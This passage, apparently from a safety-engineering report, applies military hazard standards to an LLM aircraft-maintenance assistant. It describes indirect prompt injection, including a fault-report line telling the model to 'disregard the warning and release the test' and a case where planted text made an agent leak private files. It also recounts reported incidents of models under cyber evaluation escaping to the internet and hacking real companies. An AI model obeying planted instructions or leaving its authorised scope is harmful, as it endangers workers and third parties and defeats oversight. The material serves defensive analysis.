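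Even a much better model would need safeguards. If the squadron releases 40 jobs a day and the model names the wrong aircraft once in 1,000 requests, a crew gets the wrong aircraft about once every 25 days.

Repeated calls and misread results depend partly on what the tool sends back. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) deliberately caused 21 harmless failures on ten working MCP servers, for example by requesting tools that did not exist or supplying invalid arguments. Three of the results looked like successes unless someone read the text. None of the 21 indicated whether the request was safe to resend, and the protocol has no standard field for this in an ordinary tool result.

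Mehan also gave the failures to two very small models and recorded what each chose to do next. In 105 decisions based on the original results, one model resent the failed request 24 times and the other once. These counts are weak evidence about larger models, and one person selected and coded the failures. But the field is missing from the protocol itself, so a larger sample would not change that finding. The contractor can avoid relying on the model by giving every release a unique number and having the work-order system ignore a second request with the same number.

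### Faults in fetched text

*Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant built for the Cessna 172, a light aircraft with a 961-page maintenance manual. It was tested on 400 questions that a language model wrote and specialists checked. The five pages the assistant fetched for each question included the correct one about 93% of the time, so it had to answer roughly one question in 15 without the page it needed.

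The test could not reveal whether the manual was out of date, because the researchers took both the questions and the correct answers from it. Suppose the manufacturer of the squadron's aircraft finds that wheel bolts are working loose and issues a bulletin raising their tightening torque from 40 to 55 newton-metres. The contractor has loaded the manual into the assistant's document store, but not the bulletins. The assistant finds the right page and quotes it accurately, and the mechanic tightens the bolts to 40 newton-metres. Weeks later, a wheel comes off on landing and the aircraft leaves the runway, injuring the crew.

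Nothing malfunctioned, so to find this hazard an analyst would need to ask what could go wrong when every part works as specified. Def Stan 00-056 offers another way to find it. If the contractor had been required to record its assumptions about neighbouring systems, it would have listed "the store contains every bulletin in force", and the manufacturer could have corrected that assumption.

Once the bulletins are loaded, the model may receive both 40 and 55 and choose either. It is better for the controller to remove superseded passages before they reach the model than to rely on the model to check the dates.

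The needed text can also be missing. If none of the five pages gives a torque, the model may supply a plausible figure from its training. The controller can check that any number in the answer appears on a fetched page. This would block an invented figure but not one that a fetched page gives for a different bolt.

Some tasks need more than five pages. Ha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which replacing one connector on an Airbus A320 required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents. An assistant that fetches five pages for this job will omit most of what the mechanic needs, and the mechanic may not be able to tell from the answer that anything is missing.

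The squadron has to weigh these hazards against current practice. According to research that Ha and colleagues review, technicians spend 20 to 40% of their time looking for information, and some start work without reading the manual fully. An assistant that occasionally misses a page could still be safer than a manual that technicians don't fully read. To find out, the squadron would need to compare maintenance errors with and without the assistant, but Ha and colleagues measured retrieval, answers, speed and cost instead.

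### Text that acts as an instruction

Last month a mechanic wrote in a fault report, "Pressure sensor faulty. Disregard the warning and release the test." The mechanic meant the note for a colleague working on one aircraft that day. When the assistant fetches this report during work on another aircraft, the model may treat the note as an instruction and request a release.

A language model receives the controller's rules, the mechanic's question and the fetched report as one stream of text, so data and commands share a channel. The controller can label each part, but the labels are also text, and the model may still follow a command in a part labelled as data. The airfield gun does not have this problem, because "hold fire" and "friendly position" are separate messages with different formats.

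An attacker can exploit the same weakness by planting instructions in a document that the assistant is likely to fetch. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a documented case involving GitHub, a service that stores software. Planted instructions led an agent, through ordinary uses of its tools, to read files from a private project and publish their contents in a public one.

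Military safety analysis covers deliberate attack. Clause 9.1.4 of the Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-056 requires the contractor to consider cyber security wherever "intentional or unintentional unauthorised electronic interactions" might contribute to a hazard. This wording fits the fault report because the mechanic had authority to write the report but not to release a test on another aircraft, and the effect is the same whether the sentence was careless or malicious. Clause 9.1.7 also requires contractors who use new technology to consider failure modes that nobody has seen before.

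The analyst records an attack as another cause of an existing hazard. For example, the analyst adds "planted text in a fault report" to the causes of "pressure test released while someone is in the bay", and the hazard and its mishap stay the same. Security analysts working separately in another office might never connect the planted text to that hazard.

Probability is harder to handle. A worn hose does not look for the moment when a test would do the most damage, but an attacker can. An attacker can also keep trying. If a planted instruction works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is

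1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Published success rates vary with the model, the attack and the defences. InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, contains 1,054 test cases with instructions planted in tool results. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the planted instructions about 24% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this figure does not indicate the rate for a current model. A low rate on a fixed set of attacks would also not show how a model responds to an attacker who adapts.

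It is safer to assume that planted text will sometimes work and to limit what it can do. A Model Context Protocol post on tool annotations (2026) repeats the programmer Simon Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The maintenance assistant has all three if a parts order includes a free-text note to an outside supplier. Each tool looks harmless in its own cell of the grid, so the analyst also has to follow paths through several cells.

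One defence is for the controller to track what the model has read. Once a fault report has entered the conversation, the controller could block notes to suppliers and require a mechanic's confirmation for every release. This should work even if the model is completely fooled, as long as the confirmation message comes from the controller and shows the real aircraft and job. But most conversations involve a fault report, so mechanics would see many confirmations, and Doshi and colleagues warn that people stop paying attention to confirmations when they see too many.

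### Faults on the way to the mechanic

The tablet app presents the model's output to a mechanic as an instruction. Suppose the mechanic asks for the torque of a bolt in the flight controls, and the assistant correctly answers "60 inch-pounds (5 foot-pounds)". The app puts the first number in the answer into a large box labelled "foot-pounds". The box shows 60, which is 12 times too high. The mechanic overtightens the bolt, which cracks and later breaks in flight, and the pilot loses control.

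The manual, the model and the search had no faults, so an engineer testing the assistant by reading its output would have approved this answer. The contractor can fix the problem by having the controller send the value and the unit in separate fields and the app reject any unit it doesn't recognise. The app should also show the manual page, which would fill the empty cell from manuals to tablet.

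A mechanic might notice that 60 foot-pounds is far too much for a small bolt, but is less likely to notice if the tablet sends the setting straight to an electronic wrench. The wrench also belongs on the N-squared diagram, but a squadron could easily buy one later without telling the contractor.

Rare wrong answers are dangerous in a different way. If 98% of answers are right and a mechanic asks ten questions a shift, a wrong one appears about every five shifts, by which time the mechanic has seen dozens of good answers and has little reason to open the manual. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which adapts failure modes and effects analysis to AI, includes the tendency to trust automation among the conditions that affect whether anyone detects a technical failure. A mechanic has more time to question an answer than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had, but may see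 no reason to do so.

Like the gun's operator, the mechanic is an independent check only if they have other information, such as the page itself or a torque value printed beside the bolt.

### Whether a tool schema is an interface control document

A schema looks much like an interface control document (ICD). The comparison below uses the standard fields of an MCP tool definition and result.

| Entry in an ICD | MCP equivalent |
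|---|---|
| Signal | Tool name and a free-text description |
| Format | Input schema, and an optional output schema |
| Units | Only if the developer writes them in, usually in a description |
| Rate and latency | No standard field |
| Behaviour on fault | An error flag and explanatory text |
| Agreement to changes | An optional notice that the list of tools has changed |

The format entry was already strong, and the July 2026 revision strengthened it by allowing any keyword from JSON Schema 2020-12, a language for describing data (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A developer can now require every pressure test request to include a field called "bay clear", and the controller can reject requests without it. But checking a request against the schema doesn't show whether the bay is clear, or whether the model filled in "yes" because the field was compulsory.

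Most of a tool's meaning is in its description, which the model reads when choosing a tool, so the description is part of the interface in a way that a comment in an ICD is not. If the air base changes "use after the inspector has signed" to "use when the job is ready", the schema stays the same and software that compares schemas will not detect the change, but the model may start releasing jobs earlier.

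MCP also allows a tool to carry hints, such as whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive and whether repeating a call is safe. These come closer to safety information, but controllers must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Model Context Protocol's post on annotations distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which are enforced, and a signed ICD is a contract by that definition.

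A schema is best treated as the format pages of an ICD. For the maintenance assistant, the contractor and the air base should add the units, the time limits, the conditions for using each tool, what happens after a lost reply, and a rule that changes to a description need the same approval as changes to a field. They should also record the protocol version. The ten servers in Mehan's study used three different revisions, all earlier than the July revision, which was only a few weeks old. The project plans to release a new revision every six months from March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

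MCP's output schema is also limited to describing what a tool returns. The inch-pounds error would occur in what the model writes to the mechanic's tablet, and the protocol doesn't cover that connection.

### Hazard analyses of language-model agents

Researchers have recently begun to apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to advanced AI, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes. Doshi and colleagues analyse the system most like the maintenance assistant, an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the people affected. They list everyone with a stake in the agent, what each person values and how each could lose it, then work back from those losses to the agent's behaviour.

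In one case, the user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to a colleague. There is no attacker and every tool works, so a list of component failures would probably not include this disclosure. The analysis leads to two rules. No email may contain data private to anyone but its recipient, and after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to each attendee. Separate software would enforce both rules by intercepting tool calls. For the squadron, a similar rule might allow a pressure test only directly after a mechanic confirms that the bay is clear.

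Doshi and colleagues then modelled the tools and rules in Alloy, a language for checking designs. The checker quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out. When it checked every sequence up to a set length with the rules in place, it found no leaks, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is strong evidence about the design, but Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that enforces the rules. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because the email would go out if someone labelled the appointment "public".

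*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published safety argument and finds that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that performs hazard analysis, treating the model, the checking software and the engineer on call as controllers. The paper derives 29 principles from the hazards and links each one to the place in the code that enforces it.

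These studies show that analysts can draw a useful control diagram of a language-model system. They are weaker evidence that the diagrams prevent accidents, because showing that would require following deployed systems over time. As with the missile defence assessment, the people who reported success also did the analysis.

### Too many uses to list

A sceptic could accept all this for a maintenance assistant and still object that a language model is a general-purpose tool. The gun's computer performs a few known functions, whereas a mechanic can ask a model anything, and no analyst can list every possible question, answer and misunderstanding in advance.

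The usual reply is that a deployment has a finite set of connections, even if the model has endless uses. The squadron's assistant has 17 connections, and only two of them let the controller change anything in the air base's systems, by releasing a job or ordering a part. An analyst can start from the mishaps that a released job could cause and work backwards, without predicting which conversation will lead to the release. The rule about the landing-gear bay protects the technician whether the model copied a wrong number, followed planted instructions or misunderstood a message.

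This reply works well for actions but less well for answers. The connection to the tablet can carry any sentence, and a mechanic who applies a wrong torque can cause damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an agent that can no longer change a database can still cause harm if its output influences people. The contractor can reduce this risk by having the controller copy torques and other critical values from the manual into fixed fields, but it can't do the same for general advice about what might be causing a leak.

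The reply is weakest when one connection can do almost anything. A tool that runs code fills a single cell in the grid, but the model might use it to delete files, send messages or call other tools. Users can also add new servers during a session, so the grid may go out of date. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with a specific task because it is hard to say precisely what safe behaviour would be for a general-purpose agent.

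The squadron can leave out the code tool because its mechanics don't need one. A programming agent does need one, so analysts at a company that deploys such an agent have to examine what confines the code, such as an isolated computer with no network connection or stored passwords, and list any connections that lead out of that environment.

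## Grading a language model's authority over its tools

The model in the squadron's maintenance assistant only writes text, but some of that text can start work on an aircraft. An engineer can use the US software criticality index (SwCI) to decide how much analysis and testing each use of the model needs. The index combines mishap severity with the software control category and sets the level of rigor (LOR) tasks.

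MIL-STD-882E doesn't mention language models, so the grades below are inferences from its definitions. There is some precedent for extending the standard this way. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) cites work that adapted the standard's risk assessment to language models that developers access over the internet, adding severity categories for new kinds of harm.

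### One model, several grades

Suppose the controller checks only that a request fits the tool's schema and that the mechanic has permission. Four of the assistant's functions might then get these grades:

| Function | Worst credible mishap | Severity | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the manuals | A bolt tightened to the wrong torque breaks in flight | Catastrophic | 2 | SwCI 1 |
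| Order a part | A bolt of the right size but a weaker alloy breaks in flight | Catastrophic | 3 | SwCI 2 |
| Draft a work order | A planner releases a pressure test on the wrong aircraft, killing a technician | Catastrophic | 3 if the planner checks independently, otherwise 2 | SwCI 2 or 1 |
| Release a work order | The same death, with no planner involved | Catastrophic | 1 or 2 | SwCI 1 |

Category 2 is the closest match for the first row, even though searching a manual changes nothing and the category's wording concerns information that calls for immediate action. Category 3 doesn't fit because a mechanic who sees only the answer has no independent protection against a wrong torque. Category 4 doesn't fit either, because it covers only information whose errors lead to Marginal or Negligible mishaps. Showing the manual page beside the answer, and having an inspector check the torque against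 the printed manual, would support a claim of category 3.

Most mistaken parts orders waste money and time, which isn't a mishap. The dangerous ones have to get past a storekeeper who compares the part number with the aircraft's parts list and an inspector who reads the marking on the part. These two checks justify category 3 as long as neither person relies on the assistant for the correct number.

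The release function is harder to classify because the definitions refer to control over hardware, while a work order directs a crew. If the crew always looks inside the bay before connecting the pump, someone has time to intervene and category 2 is reasonable. If the crew follows the order without looking, category 1 fits better. The index is SwCI 1 in both cases.

The grade therefore depends on what the model does in a particular system. The Department of Defense assigns the control category to a software function "in context with its system behavior", and the same model would be SwCI 5 if it were writing the squadron's newsletter. British policy also depends on use. The Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers tools that support decisions but excludes common office software when the material it produces carries little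 risk.

Grading the functions separately is justified only if they are kept apart. If the model can request a release while answering a question about torque, a sentence planted in a fault report could cause a pressure test during a manual search. The model would then need the work required for the highest index among all the tools it can reach. The controller can prevent this by offering the model the release tool only after the mechanic opens a separate release screen.

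### When a person's approval changes the grade

Adding a confirmation message doesn't automatically move a function to category 3. A mechanic who taps "yes" to "Release hydraulic pressure test?" has only the information the model supplied. A planner who checks the request against the base's own list of open jobs and telephones the bay has independent information, but it is no longer independent if the assistant also writes the list.

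The planner also needs time. At three minutes per release, 40 releases a day take two hours. If the squadron allows 20 minutes for the whole job, the planner has 30 seconds for each release, which is too short for a telephone call. In that case, an assessor should not count the planner as a protection, whatever is written in the procedure manual.

The Ministry of Defence recommends that projects judge how much influence an AI system's advice has by identifying what other information the operator has and where it comes from. For important or risky decisions, it also recommends an additional check by a subject matter expert. Neither recommendation shows how often such a check works.

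Experiments give some reason for pessimism about how well people catch a computer's errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their accurate instruments contradicted it.

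If the squadron's model names the wrong aircraft once every 25 days and mechanics approve 65% of those requests, the interval between wrong releases grows only to

25 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 38 days.

Trained mechanics may do better than students in a laboratory, but they may also do worse after seeing a thousand correct requests in a row. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of Anthropic's programming agent approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't show carelessness, but it does show how rarely a user of such a system has a reason to say no.

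### Why a trained model may never complete the SwCI 1 tasks

SwCI 1 requires analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code. In the airfield feed, an engineer reading the code could find the line that limited identity codes to six characters. If a language model copies an aircraft number from the wrong fault report, there is no such line to find, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that were adjusted in training. The program that runs the model is short enough to review, but reviewing it would not show whether the model is dangerous, since the same program could run a good model or a dangerous one.

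The standard defines software as computer instructions and computer data together, so a supplier would find it difficult to argue that the weights are data and that only the program counts as code.

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), who work on weapons for the US Navy but were giving their own views, reach a similar conclusion about machine learning in general. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, they argue that completing all the LOR tasks would probably be impossible for a machine-learning function that could lead to a Catastrophic hazard. One common code-level method, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Testers can do this for a rule such as "release if the bay is clear and the inspector has signed", but a network's weights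 don't form a list of conditions they can work through.

Under Table VI, incomplete SwCI 1 tasks count as a High contribution to risk, and the program manager must either pay for the missing work or seek acceptance of the risk. We can infer that acceptance is the only option when no amount of money will complete the code analysis, so a squadron would need an acquisition executive's signature even if its assistant had never made a mistake.

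Moving to SwCI 2 may not solve the problem, because it removes the code analysis but keeps the design analysis, which is also difficult. According to the Ministry of Defence, machine learning engineers often lose the trace from a requirement to the code at the detailed description of how the software will work. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what architecture, design or code analysis would mean when the developer has only a limited understanding of how the network works. If nobody can answer that for the assistant, its SwCI 2 functions would be recorded as Serious.

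There are two ways to contest this strict reading. First, the standard doesn't prescribe a method of design analysis, so a study of the training data, or experiments on the network's internal workings, could count. The squadron's contractor would struggle to do this with a rented model whose training data it has never seen. Second, paragraph 4.4.1 lets a military service formally approve alternative tables, so a service could write tasks suited to trained models and accept their completion as enough. It would then have to explain why those tasks give as much confidence as reading the code, which is hard when so little evidence supports the original tasks.

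### What the squadron can do instead

The standard's order of precedence runs from removing a hazard down to procedures and training. Applied to the release function, it gives this ranking:

| Response | Place in the order | Effect on the model's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the release tool | First, for this route to the hazard | Nothing left to grade except the drafts |
| Allow only low-hazard jobs | Second, a design change that lowers severity | SwCI 3 or 4 if the worst mishap is Marginal |
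| Put a fixed check between model and tool | Third, an engineered feature | SwCI 2 at best |
| Ask a person to confirm | Usually last, as a procedure | None without independent information and time |
| Test on a large scale | Unranked, because testing alone changes nothing in the system | None |
| Accept the risk | Unranked, for the same reason | None |

#### Removing or limiting the tool

Removing the release tool adds little work. If releasing a job by hand takes a minute, the squadron's 40 daily jobs take 40 minutes. Without the tool, the model can no longer start a test by itself, but the hazard remains because a planner can still release a draft that names the wrong aircraft.

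The air base could also give the assistant an account that can release only certain jobs, such as cleaning a cabin or inspecting a tyre. The base's software would enforce this limit regardless of what the model wrote. If the worst mishap from a permitted job is a sprained ankle and a few lost work days, the severity is Marginal. The index is then SwCI 3, or SwCI 4 if the function qualifies for category 3. SwCI 4 requires only safety-specific tests, which can be completed on a trained model.

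This is the simplest way around the LOR problem, and it follows Nagy and Sivapragasam's advice to make safety depend less on AI software. It relies on somebody reviewing the list of permitted jobs, because even a harmless-sounding job like "Clean engine bay" can be dangerous if the cleaning fluid is flammable and the engine is hot.

#### A check that engineers can analyse

If the assistant must release pressure tests, the contractor can put a small conventional program between the model and the work-order system. It might allow a release only if:

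- the aircraft number matches the job open on the tablet;
- the base's records show no open job in the landing-gear bay;
- an inspector has signed for the repair;
- nobody has already released this test.

Each condition is either true or false, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and only one permits a release. A tester can try all 16 in a morning. Modified condition/decision coverage needs only five tests, one with every condition true and four with a different condition false each time. The model has too many possible inputs to test them all. If it reads 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs.

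British guidance supports this approach. The Ministry of Defence requires measures that constrain an AI component's behaviour, such as limits on place, time or function. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), the Military Aviation Authority suggests safety monitors built with traditional techniques to bound the system as a whole. The notice mainly covers systems that affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. Logistics software is outside this main scope, though the Authority says the notice's principles may still be useful there.

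The check is safety-critical software and would probably be SwCI 1 itself, which is acceptable because engineers can analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code. The benefit to the model's own grade is smaller. Category 3 requires redundant, independent protections, so the check has to be combined with another protection, such as a crew that always looks inside the bay. Nagy and Sivapragasam regard category 3 as the safest category available for a potentially fatal function that controls hardware or supplies safety-critical information. The model therefore remains at SwCI 2, and on the strict reading its contribution is still Serious because the design analysis is missing.

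The check also depends on complete records. If a technician opens the bay without logging the job, all four conditions can be true while someone is inside. And the check can't verify the answer to a mechanic's question about torque, because no short list of conditions can establish that a paragraph of advice is correct.

A second language model could check requests that a fixed rule can't cover. Anthropic built one for its programming agent and reported that it wrongly blocked about 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed about 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. These are the developer's own figures, and with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A checker that catches most bad actions is useful, but engineers can't review its behaviour in code either, and a planted instruction that fools the first model may also fool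 the checker. The squadron could use it as an extra layer, but shouldn't cite it to justify a lower index.

#### Testing in place of analysis

Large-scale testing is much easier for the assistant than for the airfield gun. To claim with 95% confidence that the model names the wrong aircraft in fewer than one release in a million, the contractor needs about three million clean trials. If a simulated conversation takes 20 seconds and 1,000 copies run at once, that takes

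3,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 60,000 seconds,

or about 17 hours. The contractor could repeat the whole test whenever the model changed.

The claim would apply only to conversations like the simulated ones. A real mechanic may use local slang, paste in half a fault report or ask about two aircraft at once. In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) gives several reasons why results from particular tests are hard to generalise, including sensitivity to small changes in input, the opacity of some models, their dependence on training data, and how quickly developers change the systems.

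British authorities differ in how much weight they give to testing. The Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain a single decision by a machine-learning system, but argues that testing can still reveal the overall level of risk. The Military Aviation Authority is stricter, saying that nobody can feasibly test an AI component in all foreseeable conditions and that such testing "is no substitute for appropriate development assurance". The ministry's position is adequate for a cleaning job, but the Aviation Authority's makes more sense for a pressure test that can kill someone.

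Test results are more persuasive as part of a larger argument. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based assurance framework for US defence AI, similar to a British safety case. The contractor might claim that no pressure test starts while a bay is open, and support this with the analysis of the fixed check, the 16 test results and monthly records of blocked requests. Most of that evidence would still apply if the model changed, but it wouldn't count as completing the tasks in the standard unless the service had approved an alternative table.

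#### Accepting what is left

Formally accepting a risk is legitimate and sometimes the right choice. A squadron at war might reasonably accept a Serious risk to get aircraft back into the air sooner. For AI components with a major or higher risk, the Ministry of Defence recommends recording why the project chose AI over existing technology. The Military Aviation Authority wants the safety case to include the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of the risk.

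Acceptance under Table VI is weak because the rating contains so little information. An untested model and a model with three million clean trials are both rated High if the code analysis is missing. An official who receives a High rating for every AI function will soon sign without reading, so the programme should send the test results and the list of safeguards with the form.

The squadron should probably stop the assistant from releasing hazardous jobs, let it release a short list of low-hazard jobs through the fixed check, and show the manual page with every answer. The squadron would then not have to accept a High contribution for releases. The answers about torque would still be the hardest function to grade, and would need the inspector.

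### Defence guidance on machine learning

The Ministry of Defence calls the first part of JSP 936 its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. It combines compulsory requirements with recommended good practice, and its cover note describes it as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. Contractors may not be able to see all of the detail, because the second part was not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an AI ethics tool made with the ministry's research laboratory. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the first part in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty in applying it. The abstract reproduced in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* lists the adequacy of the evidence and argument first, and the squadron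 has the same problem.

The Military Aviation Authority says it can't yet prescribe how to resolve the problems with detailed requirements and their verification unless the system's architecture reduces the risk. Developers of certified aircraft systems therefore have to agree their approach with the regulator case by case.

US policy gives more guidance on testing AI-enabled systems than on what could replace code analysis. A Department of Defense manual, DoDM 5000.101, covers the testing of AI-enabled systems, including those that use neural networks, on every acquisition pathway. But the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities begin code-level work by choosing which functions and modules to analyse, which assumes that the software has modules with identifiable purposes.

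The closest thing to an AI version of the LOR tasks comes from the Navy. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) lists 14 tasks across five stages of development and puts the first nine in an AI development plan that the contractor would deliver to the government. Nagy was also leading a joint effort to turn such work into standards. No defence body appears to have published a comparable set of tasks in 2025 or 2026, although the Army's revised software safety regulation or MIL-STD-882F could include one. Until a service formally approves tasks like these, a contractor could complete all 14 and still have to record the assistant's release function as High.

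## Dividing responsibility between model developers, tool providers and deployers

Military contracts assign safety work to particular companies, and a named official accepts the risk that remains. The squadron's maintenance assistant also depends on several organisations, but the developer of the model, its most important part, probably sells to the squadron's contractor on the same terms as to any other customer.

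### Matching the roles

| Military role | Counterpart | In the maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a sealed component | Model developer | The company that rents out the model |
| Associate contractor | Tool provider | The air base, which runs the work-order and parts systems |
| Associate contractor | Owner of a retrieval source | The aircraft's manufacturer for the manuals, the air base for the fault reports |
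| Prime contractor | Integrator, which connects the model to tools and data | The contractor that builds the controller and tablet app |
| Buyer, user and official who accepts the risk | Deploying organisation, or deployer | The air force and its squadron |

This mapping is an inference. It suits the squadron fairly well, because the air force pays the contractor and has authority over the base. It suits many civilian deployments badly, such as a small repair firm whose manager rents the same model and spends an afternoon connecting it to the firm's email, a parts supplier's ordering service and a free tool from the internet.

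This firm has no prime contractor. The manager integrated the system, perhaps without thinking of it as engineering. No customer has power over all the suppliers, whereas at the airfield the government could amend the contracts for both the gun and the feed. The parts supplier and the model developer may not even know that their products are connected. The manager also accepted the developer's standard terms by ticking a box, and so had no chance to ask for two months' warning of a change.

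Flow-down, the passing of requirements to suppliers, tends to stop at the integrator. The Ministry of Defence doesn't accept this as an excuse from contractors. Def Stan 00-056 applies equally to off-the-shelf products, and if a product meets another standard that falls short, the contractor must write safety requirements to cover the gap. The contractor must also have its subcontractors' work audited, and may use a third party for this or assess a subcontractor's own internal audit. For a rented model, the developer's published tests and an outside evaluator's report might serve as part of the audit evidence.

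### The record for the model's interface

For the connection between the model and the controller, the two-way record of assumptions under clause 7.2 of the British standard might look like this:

| Subject | What the integrator assumes about the model | What the developer assumes about the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The same name always means the same behaviour | The integrator retests when the name changes |
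| Surroundings | The model works within the limits described in its input | That description is true |
| Fetched text | The model won't obey a command in a fault report | The controller blocks harmful requests |
| Errors | Wrong aircraft numbers are rarer than some agreed rate | Someone checks the numbers that matter |
| Missing facts | The model asks instead of guessing | Somebody is there to answer |
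| Written reasoning | It shows why the model made a request | Nobody uses it as the only check |
| Filters | The developer's filters are running | The integrator knows which filters its version lacks |
| Service faults | The developer reports them promptly | The integrator watches for odd output |

Comparing the columns shows where each party relies on the other. In the third row, the integrator expects the model to ignore planted commands, while the developer expects the controller to catch the result if the model doesn't. Either party, reading only its own column, could conclude that the hazard was under control.

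The second row has already failed in practice.

### A connection that two companies misunderstood

Irregular, a security company, tests unreleased models for several leading developers. In one kind of test, a model must break into an imitation network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers switch off some of the model's safeguards for these tests to measure what it can do without them.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that three Anthropic models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. This was false because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither knew the connection was open.

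Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August. In a statement to CNN quoted by Willison (2026), a Meta spokesperson attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google said the model had stopped each time after recognising that the systems were real. Google had not thought public disclosure necessary, because the companies had suffered no harm. OpenAI also reported an incident from Irregular's tests.

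Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all these disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, where a fictional company's name matched a real web address. Anthropic's account doesn't quite fit, since its three incidents came from three different scenarios, with the open internet connection as their shared cause.

In a note to clause 7.2, the Ministry of Defence warns that misunderstandings can occur where technical and organisational interfaces coincide. Irregular's tests had a technical interface, the network connection, and an organisational one, the agreement between two companies about whether that connection should be open. Irregular sometimes allows controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. It also varies the settings between tests and typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish. Under those conditions, two companies could easily have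 different beliefs about the same setting.

#### Who was supposed to check

None of these accounts names a person or company whose job was to confirm that the connection was closed. Anthropic lists checks that could have helped, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the tests live and reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. US congressman Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic had not answered his question about who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

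Some of these checks are much better than others. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Its later search found six affected runs among 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had a chance of only

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

of including even one of them. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have needed about 55,000 transcripts, and would then have had to recognise what they were reading. An engineer who tried to load an ordinary web page from inside the test environment could have found the open connection in a minute.

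Anthropic's search also missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

#### What changed

Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations and admitted, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

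- block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape the environment, under close supervision, before the real tests begin;
- confirm that each task has a solution inside the environment;
- monitor every run live and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the evaluator wrongly assumes there is no connection, the claim misleads the model, while the instruction is still correct.

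Irregular plans to document each test's setup, assumptions and parameters and agree them with its customers, which is close to what clause 7.2 requires. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has also cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Outsiders can't easily judge the rest of its fixes. A critic quoted by The Record pointed out that Irregular had given no dates, named owners or verification criteria for the corrective work.

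The new practices make the evaluator responsible for verifying the connection. The developer should also see the result before each run, or it will again rely on a check it cannot confirm took place.

#### One supplier behind four developers

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents mainly reflect how a supplier was managed, rather than four developers separately losing control of their models. This persuasively explains how the models reached the internet. Irregular, the supplier, was a shared cause, like the dead transponder that removes both of the airfield gun's identifications, and each developer could see only its own tests. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July.

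Changing suppliers would be difficult. CNBC counted Irregular among the few organisations able to run such advanced tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic told CNBC they were still working with the company, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026).

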